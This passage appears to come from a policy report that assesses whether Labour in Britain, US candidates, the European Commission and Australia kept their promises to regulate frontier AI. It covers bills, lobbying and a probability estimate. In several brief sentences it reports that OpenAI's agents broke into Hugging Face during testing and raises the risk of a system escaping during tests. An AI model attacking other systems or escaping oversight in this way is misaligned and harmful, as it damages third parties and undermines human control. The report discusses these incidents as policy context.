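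Miller describes something much narrower in *Cyber security*, a comment piece for LBC. He writes that the new clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

It is too early to say who is right, because even the minister was unsure. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers will set the details in secondary legislation (rules made under an act) after consulting industry. On Smith's reading, the bill could eventually justify a score of partly fulfilled because it would put enforceable duties on some developers, while Miller's reading is that it would mostly help the government find out afterwards what went wrong.

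The bill was not law at the start of December, so it does not yet count towards keeping the promise on either reading. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

Some peers tried to use the same bill to get closer to the original promise. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposed. Both proposals appear in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers could therefore have used the bill to honour what Kyle had said about the institute.

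### The half of the sentence that became law

In the same manifesto sentence, Labour promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. In the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in February 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by making sexualised images of women.

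Labour therefore passed half of the promise into law within a year of the election and brought it into force within 20 months, but had not produced a draft law for the other half.

The difference can't be due to a lack of interest in AI or a general inability to pass laws. The deepfake offence mainly punishes the individuals who make the images and places little burden on AI developers. Hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice publicly. The previous government had planned a similar offence, and a suitable bill was already going through Parliament.

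Regulating developers was harder in almost every way. Officials had to decide which models to cover, what tests to require and who would judge the results. The companies were rich and mostly foreign, and the government wanted their investment. This comparison is equally consistent with the view that business pressure undoes safety promises and with the simpler explanation that governments do the easy things first.

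### Possible reasons for the delay

There is good evidence that a wish to stay close to Washington contributed to the delay. The Guardian reported this as the reason for the first postponement, and it fits Britain's behaviour in Paris and at the UN. Darren Jones, Starmer's former chief secretary, said in September 2026 that Britain has "special access to American AI models" through AISI, and that this was partly why the government would want to remain "in lock step with the United States".

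Jones had recently worked at the centre of government, so he probably knew how ministers thought. But he was talking about the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, which he wanted Burnham to join, not the missing bill. Washington's influence also can't explain the hedged wording of July 2024, because Joe Biden was still president and his administration supported safety testing.

Jones's remark also links American policy to AISI's reliance on voluntary access. Ministers have often cited that access to defend their approach. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

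Later that summer, Anthropic decided not to submit a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing before release. Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, reported fears that this was part of a strategy to keep new models under American control. By October, AISI was again testing major American models before release. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with the developers and the US government.

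This episode supports both sides of the argument. It shows what Britain could lose by annoying the companies or the White House, but also that Britain could lose its access without passing any law. Kyle had promised a law that would make sharing test data a legal duty.

A British law would bind a foreign company only if it wanted to do business in Britain, and the company might respond by releasing its models there later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. The EU already has a law on powerful models and Britain doesn't, so the gap of four percentage points gives a very rough idea of how many more releases a British law might delay or prevent. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the EU and Britain also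 differ in other rules, such as those on competition.

Hopes of investment probably mattered too, but the evidence is less direct. Starmer and Trump signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025. The deal came after both postponements, so it can't have caused them, although ministers may already have been hoping for something like it. Hansen suspects that American technology companies had "captured" British policy.

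In 2026, OpenAI pulled out of a planned data centre in Britain, citing regulation and high energy costs. Political scientists would recognise this as the structural power of business, since the government had made such projects central to its plans for growth. But Britain had no law on frontier AI that OpenAI could have been objecting to, and Narayan disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive.

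The copyright dispute explains only the second delay. Musicians, authors and publishers objected to proposals to let AI companies train models on their work unless they opted out. The House of Lords took their side and repeatedly sent the data bill back to the Commons in 2025, which may well have made ministers reluctant to introduce another AI bill. But Kyle did not have to put copyright and safety in the same bill. Once he decided to, the safety rules had to wait for agreement on a much more contentious subject, on which AI companies and the creative industries were opposed.

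Sobel, who wants a law, blamed "competing priorities". That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why AI safety ranked below the data act, the cyber security bill and the fracking bill, all of which Labour found time for. The simplest explanation may be that few ministers cared very much about AI safety until the autumn of 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that even in October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

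American pressure and the need for access together seem to best explain the delay since early 2025, with the copyright dispute adding to it. This ranking is tentative because ministers have never fully explained publicly why they postponed the bill.

### Who lobbied

After the election, Transformer called it "a pretty safe bet" that companies would lobby hard to weaken any regulation. Before the election, the British company Faculty AI already had an employee on secondment in Kyle's office to work on AI policy. Transformer also relayed a report that Kirsty Innes of the think tank Labour Together was "effectively writing the party's AI policy". The policy produced with this outside help still included binding regulation, so the secondment is weak evidence that industry had captured the policy.

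No public document comparable to Haley Barbour's memo about carbon dioxide shows a company asking ministers to drop the bill. Such a document may exist, but companies had less need to lobby against the bill once the government had decided on its own to wait.

Most publicly visible lobbying has been for regulation. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, began with no contacts in Parliament, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome in July 2026 that more than 125 parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. That is less than a tenth of the members of the two houses.

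ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and had earlier helped him with an amendment to the cyber security bill. That amendment would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

Some of the companies say they want legislation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published proposed principles for AI laws in November 2026, including testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. This doesn't prove that the industry would accept Labour's law, since a company can support legislation in general and still oppose the details, but it makes it harder for ministers to claim that developers would never accept any law.

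### The government's defence

Ministers argue that they have made Britain safer without a new law. AISI has become one of the most capable public bodies of its kind, and developers have used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a minister also pointed to up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

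They also argue that existing law covers much of what AI does. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans unfairly, for example, is already subject to equality law and answerable to its regulator. In its reply to the human rights committee on November 20, the government again emphasised the role of specialist regulators.

Both arguments have some merit, and a badly designed law could have done harm. A bill written in 2024 might not have covered AI agents that attack other companies' systems, a problem that became obvious only in 2026. But existing law mostly applies when someone uses a product. It gives AISI no right to examine a model before release, and equality law is of little use against a system that escapes during testing.

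Burnham's case for an international agreement is better, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and a dangerous model trained abroad could harm Britain regardless of British law. But Labour already knew where the companies were when it promised in June 2024 to regulate them. Britain can also require developers to test their models before selling them there while it negotiates with other countries.

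Narayan came closest to renewing the pledge. In a speech on October 12, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government proposed its cyber amendment a week later, which partly addressed her objection about regulatory power, but it still had no timetable for an AI law.

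### The score in December 2026

| What Labour or Kyle promised | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models | No bill, draft or timetable |
| A statutory footing for the AI Safety Institute | Renamed, with no statutory powers |
| A legal duty to share test data | Companies share by agreement |
| A duty to tell the government about plans for more capable systems | None |
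| Independent oversight of safety tests | A proposed aim of the Manchester Compact |
| A ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | In force since February 2026 |

The pledge to regulate developers has not been fulfilled, but it is delayed rather than broken, because the next election need not take place until August 2029 and neither Starmer nor Burnham has openly renounced it. If the term ended today, the pledge should be scored "not fulfilled". AISI's work would not raise the score to "partial", because Labour promised legal duties and the institute relies on developers' consent.

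A coder who forgot that the deepfake ban is a separate pledge could too generously mark the whole manifesto sentence as partly fulfilled.

The government is running short of time to pass an AI bill before the next election. The lawyers writing on Mondaq do not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. The government can introduce a bill without one, but it would still need to draft it, consult on it and get it through both houses. Ministers announced the cyber security bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, and it still had not passed at the start of December 2026. If Burnham announced an AI bill now and it moved at the same speed, it would still not have passed in April 2029, four months before the last possible election date.

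## AI promises in the United States, the European Union and Australia

In its July 2024 platform, the US Republican Party promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" on AI, which Biden had signed in October 2023. Repeal would remove some duties on AI developers, whereas Labour had promised British voters a month earlier that it would introduce new ones.

The strictest part of the order required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and share their safety test results. Peter Kyle had promised a similar duty for Britain. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that some of the order's duties started at 10²⁶ floating-point operations of computing used to train a model.

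Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, fully fulfilling his pledge within hours of returning to office. Because Biden had issued the order without Congress, Trump could cancel it without a vote. He also did not have to consult anyone or write a replacement.

Governments are much slower to keep promises to create a safety rule, as Labour has been. The repeal freed AI companies from a duty, which fits the view that business pressure decides which promises governments keep. But it fits mandate theory just as well, because Republicans wanted the policy and had the power to carry it out.

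The government still intervened in AI after the repeal. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. None of this broke the pledge, because Republicans had promised only to repeal one order.

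### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

AI mattered more in this election than in any previous one, though it's easy to exaggerate how much. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts of the poll describe the question as covering AI as well as data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin add that voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*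 (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

People can also oppose data centres without supporting tests of AI models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A politician could satisfy many of these voters by protecting their water supply and keeping their electricity bills down, without passing any rule on frontier AI.

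But two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction, by Talking Points Memo's count. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit instead counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Voters adopted these policies themselves rather than trusting a candidate to do it later, although officials still have to enforce them.

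### What the winners promised

American parties adopt national platforms only in presidential election years, so individual candidates made most of the AI promises in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several of these promises. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, based his campaign on opposing local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, proposed banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. He also wanted an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches.

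Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, won a House seat there. He proposed independently verified safety standards, fines for companies that violate them and whistleblower protections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign.

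In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centre construction and defeated the governor, Greg Abbott. Abbott had called for Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced during the election year that the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and that officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Hinojosa said the pause was "in name only". Without Public Citizen's check, voters might have voted believing that Abbott had already fully kept his promise.

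Some winners made their AI promises only after the vote. Two days after the election, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, promised to regulate chatbots and demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. The promise came too late to win her votes in that election, but it is specific enough to hold her to.

### Money from both sides of the AI industry

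Two networks of political committees spent most of the AI money in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which had significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a narrower count from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which found that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference comes from state races, such as Florida's election for governor, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. The rest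 probably comes from different counting methods. Both networks spent far less than the crypto industry's main committee, which spent $166 million, or Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, according to Stan, on a Republican senator, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

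The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In Florida, Leading the Future backed Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

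The industry's money therefore did little to stop candidates from promising regulation. But companies can still try to keep those promises from becoming law, and they only need to persuade enough legislators to block or weaken a bill. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's money, which may be true for as long as voters follow the issue.

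### Three bills on frontier AI

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What the developer would have to satisfy |
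|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Reporting and audits, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | A licensing system, with approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, before the company uses or releases a model |

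Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties.

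The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other duties would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it after early July 2027, those duties would not begin until the Congress that passed it had ended.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. That version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. It offers the public more protection, but Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not signed on to it.

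Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, hopes to pass a narrower bill before the new Congress sits. His AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. He introduced it with a Republican two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not cover it.

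### The votes a federal law would need

Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own if they stay united. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a vote indefinitely. Democrats have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republican votes.

Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On current figures, at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to vote against him. A federal AI law will almost certainly need either Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override him.

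Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces". His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including an accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September. But the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump could plausibly sign such a bill, particularly if it let him decide how strictly to apply it.

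Democrats also have to settle who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a rush of competing proposals before the election. Each sponsor can claim to keep a promise to regulate AI while refusing to support anyone else's bill.

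Companies that favour regulation will try to shape the details. In October, Anthropic, the main corporate backer of the pro-regulation committees, was pitching a draft bill more limited than the laws some of the candidates had promised. It would let the government seek to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A federal judge would have to order the suspension. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

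### What would count as keeping the American promises

The new Congress first meets on January 3, 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether its members have kept their promises, but the tests for judging them can be set now.

| Winner | What they called for | What would fulfil it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Lawrence | A pause on AI development | A law that stops development of advanced models for a period | A study, a hearing or a limit on data centres |
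| Abdul El-Sayed | Bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, a safety agency and breach reporting | A law containing all four | Breach reporting alone, which would be partial |
| Scott Wiener | Verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection | A law that makes all three binding | The revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding safety standards |
| Gina Hinojosa | A moratorium on data centre construction in Texas | A halt to construction in force across the state | A pause in new permits while permitted projects go ahead |

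A single senator or representative can't pass a law, so a fair observer should keep two scores. The first is for whether members did what they could, by sponsoring and voting for the policy they had called for. Ringquist and Dasse used a similar test for environmental promises. The second score is for whether the public got the policy, which also depends on everyone else. Lawrence could vote for a pause at every opportunity and get a perfect first score while AI development continued as before.

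Hinojosa will have fewer excuses, because Abbott has already shown that state officials can stop issuing permits. States have also moved faster than Congress on frontier AI. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois added a requirement for annual independent audits in July 2026. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A candidate who promised state rules needs the governor and legislature to agree, and Democrats won control of both in six more states.

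### Von der Leyen's first hundred days

In the European Union, Ursula von der Leyen made her promise of a law on AI to members of the European Parliament. National leaders nominated her in July 2019 to head the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. She had not stood in the parliamentary elections two months earlier, but she needed the new parliament to elect her. On July 16, the day of the vote, she published a programme in which she promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI in her first 100 days. She won with 383 votes, nine more than she needed, to 327 against.

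This is a borderline case of an election promise. She made it to win a vote, which is what makes such promises worth studying, and it was easy to check because it specified an action and a deadline. But citizens had no chance to vote for or against her based on it. It should count as a promise made to win office but, like Gore's December statement on the incinerator, should not be averaged with manifesto pledges.

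The Commission took office on December 1, 2019, which put the 100-day deadline in early March 2020. On February 19, it published a white paper setting out options and inviting comments. It proposed the law itself on April 21, 2021, more than a year late. The Commission probably missed the deadline because 100 days was too short to draft a law on so large a subject. The pandemic doesn't explain the delay, because the Commission had chosen to consult first before lockdowns began in most of Europe. Von der Leyen proposed the law within her term but missed the deadline she had promised, so "partly fulfilled" is fair.

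The European Parliament and national governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, after adding duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Their failure is some evidence that a safety law can survive pressure on behalf of national companies.

But the EU has postponed the act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed a delay. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force, moving the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already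 cover.

The Commission's best defence was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That was true, and enforcing the rules without those standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. The companies had made the same argument, so it is unclear from the sequence of events whether the Commission gave in to them or agreed with them. The delay did not break von der Leyen's 2019 promise, because she had promised only to propose a law. But Europeans will wait at least 16 months longer for much of the protection that the law was supposed to provide.

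### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia is sometimes mentioned alongside Britain as a country whose Labour government promised AI rules and dropped them. In September 2024, Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. The government set the guardrails aside in its national AI plan of December 2025 and relied mainly on existing laws, together with a new AI Safety Institute.

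The guardrails do not appear to have been an election commitment. Husic published them in a consultation paper more than two years after his party, Labor, won office. The paper asked for views on three ways of putting them into law, from changing existing rules one sector at a time to passing a single AI act. Labor then won the May 2025 election, apparently without pledging to enact any of the three. Under the definitions used for the British case, a minister's statement in office is government policy, so the government is fairly described as having abandoned a proposal.

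The decision is still important. Anyone who read the paper could reasonably have expected some kind of law, and the government had enough allies in the Senate to pass one, since Labor and the Greens together held a majority there from July 2025. Husic lost his job as minister after the election. In August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until ministers had checked existing laws for gaps. It worried that new rules would discourage investment and slow the gains from AI.

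Business groups had made similar arguments, and the government wanted investment in data centres, so the structural power of business may have played a part. The Productivity Commission's advice is equally good evidence that ministers changed their minds after hearing a reasoned case. Labor had consulted on mandatory rules but had not pledged them at the election, so it could drop the idea without breaking its word to voters.

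## How far the record on hazardous technologies carries over to AI

Anyone who has read about the Ohio incinerator and George W. Bush's carbon dioxide pledge may expect promises on AI safety to go the same way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments have reversed safety promises on hazardous technologies under pressure from business or a weak economy.
2. Promises on AI safety face the same pressure.
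3. So governments will probably reverse those promises too.

The record shows that some safety promises failed under pressure, but not that most did, so it does not support saying that promises on AI will probably fail. Bush dropped his pledge after coal companies objected, but Moon Jae-in gave up his after a citizens' panel voted to finish the reactors. Angela Merkel broke a promise that business had wanted her to keep. Barack Obama's halt to the Yucca Mountain project has lasted since 2010.

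Relying on famous cases can also greatly distort the record. Suppose governments break 30 of every 100 safety promises. If historians and journalists write about nine in ten of the broken promises but only one in ten of the kept ones, readers will hear of 27 failures and seven successes, and will conclude that about 80 percent of safety promises fail instead of 30 percent.

It is probably more useful to ask how likely a government is to fulfil an AI promise than how likely it is to reverse one, because a government can also dilute a promise or let it lapse.

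### A rough calculation

One way to avoid relying on famous cases is to start from the average for all pledges and adjust it for what is unusual about AI. In the 12-country comparison, British single-party majority governments at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges, or odds of about 6.1 to 1.

Labour's AI pledge would impose costs on internationally mobile firms, meaning firms that can shift their business between countries. If pledges like this are more common among the broken ones than among the kept ones, its chances are worse than average. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the correction:

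odds for a pledge that burdens mobile firms = overall odds ÷ R

Here R is the share of broken pledges that burden mobile firms, divided by the share of kept pledges that do.

Take 1,000 British pledges, of which governments kept 860 and broke 140. Suppose 5 percent of the kept pledges, or 43, burdened mobile firms. If such pledges were three times as common among the broken ones (15 percent, or 21), governments would have kept 43 of the 64 that burdened mobile firms, or 67 percent. If they were ten times as common (50 percent, or 70), governments would have kept 43 of 113, or 38 percent. The 5 percent figure doesn't affect these results because it cancels out.

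| Assumed value of R | Chance of fulfilment, starting from 86% | Chance of fulfilment, starting from 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 86% | 59% |
| 3 | 67% | 32% |
| 10 | 38% | 13% |

The last column starts from the average for governing parties in all 12 countries, and failure becomes more likely than success once R passes about 1.4. If we start from the British rate instead, R has to pass 6.1. Two people who agree about business pressure could therefore disagree about an AI promise because they have different kinds of government in mind.

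The values of three and ten are assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured the real value. To measure it, researchers could take the pledges that Thomson and colleagues scored and ask coders who don't know the outcomes to mark those that would burden mobile firms. They would need data from many countries, because British governments in the manuscript failed completely on only 81 pledges. Even if 15 percent of those burdened mobile firms, there would be only about a dozen cases to study.

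The closest evidence is Schneider and Thomson's study of globalization, in which the odds of keeping a promise were about four times as high in fairly closed economies as in very open ones. This makes an R of three seem plausible, but they compared countries, not types of pledge, so their result can't replace the missing figure.

Both starting rates also count partial fulfilment as success, so the chance of getting the full promised law is lower. The calculation estimates a government's chances as of election day, so Labour's almost two and a half years without a draft bill should lower the estimate further.

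### How AI differs from a reactor or an incinerator

AI developers can train a model in one country and decline to release it in another, so their threats to leave are more credible than threats from a company with a reactor or an incinerator. Data centres stay where they are built, but promises to regulate frontier AI mostly concern the models.

A fixed site also has neighbours who can press politicians to keep their promises. Nevada's politicians have kept Yucca Mountain closed for years, and residents of East Liverpool were still pressing Al Gore to keep his word when he ran for president in 2000. People who live near data centres have organised very effectively, but few of them object mainly to the AI models, so promises to test those models lack the local defenders that some promises about hazardous plants have had.

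Politicians have less of a legal excuse for breaking safety promises on AI than on earlier technologies. The owners of the Ohio incinerator and the Korean reactors already had permits, which officials could not ignore. AI developers in most places need no permit to release a model, so a government that wants to regulate them has no permit to revoke. The Trump administration has restricted models even without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune noted that it did this with few rules and little transparency, which is a reason to want a proper law, but it would be hard for the same government to claim that it lacked the power to act.

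Only a few companies build the most powerful models. They are therefore easier to inspect than thousands of factories, but by George Stigler's reasoning they can also organise more easily against a rule. Their nationality matters too, because Britain worries that American companies will release their models elsewhere. In the United States, where many of the leading companies are based, the usual worry is about foreign rivals. Trump has used the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

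AI also changes much faster than a power station. A reactor is much the same four years after a politician promises to close it, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law drafted for the models of 2024 might miss the main dangers of 2026, so ministers have a real reason to wait until they understand the technology better. But newer models will always be on the way, so a government can use this reason to delay indefinitely. A better solution is to put the basic duties in law and let a regulator update the tests.

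Accidents have often pushed governments to act on nuclear power, but AI accidents are harder for the public to see. Everybody knew which reactor had melted down at Three Mile Island. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted bills in Congress, but Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. IBTimes UK reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who was responsible even for the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Many small incidents with uncertain causes may worry voters without giving them one event to rally around.

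AI promises therefore face partly different pressures from promises about other hazardous technologies. Governments have fewer legal obstacles to keeping them, but AI companies can relocate more easily, and there is no town to complain when a promised bill is not introduced. These differences make a quiet lapse more likely than the kind of open reversal that ended Bush's pledge.

### Developers that ask for regulation

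Coal-burning utilities fought Bush's promised limit on carbon dioxide, and the owners of the Ohio incinerator wanted to start burning waste as soon as they could. Some leading AI developers, by contrast, now ask governments to regulate them. If they mean it, industry opposition, the main reason to expect promises about AI to fail, is much weaker.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for AI safety rules is fairly new. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. According to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then told Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though "we are not certain of this". In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". A year later, it asked California to add rules to SB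 53, the state's new law on frontier AI.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and urging Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which is very close to Labour's "handful of companies". He also endorsed four California bills, saying that OpenAI had not supported some of them before but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

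Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He proposed that:

- every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. The other steps depend on rivals and governments.

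In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, Amodei (2026) called for legislation under which companies would assess risks before training or using advanced models internally, independent testers would check the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up, the government could stop its training or use. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

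A company can have a selfish reason to want such a law and still be sincere. Suppose a developer that delays a model by three months loses $5 billion if its rivals carry on, but only $1 billion if they delay too. If it values the extra safety at $2 billion, it won't delay alone, but it would support a law that made everyone delay. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses by itself raises little concern under US competition law, but an agreement between competitors to pause is riskier. Developers that want to slow down together therefore have good reason to ask the government for help.

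### Reasons to doubt the companies

Support from part of an industry has not always been enough to make a government keep a safety promise. Enron wanted limits on carbon dioxide in 2001, and the coal companies still won. AI companies are similarly divided, and even a single company can be divided internally. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the political network that campaigned for light regulation in the 2026 midterms.

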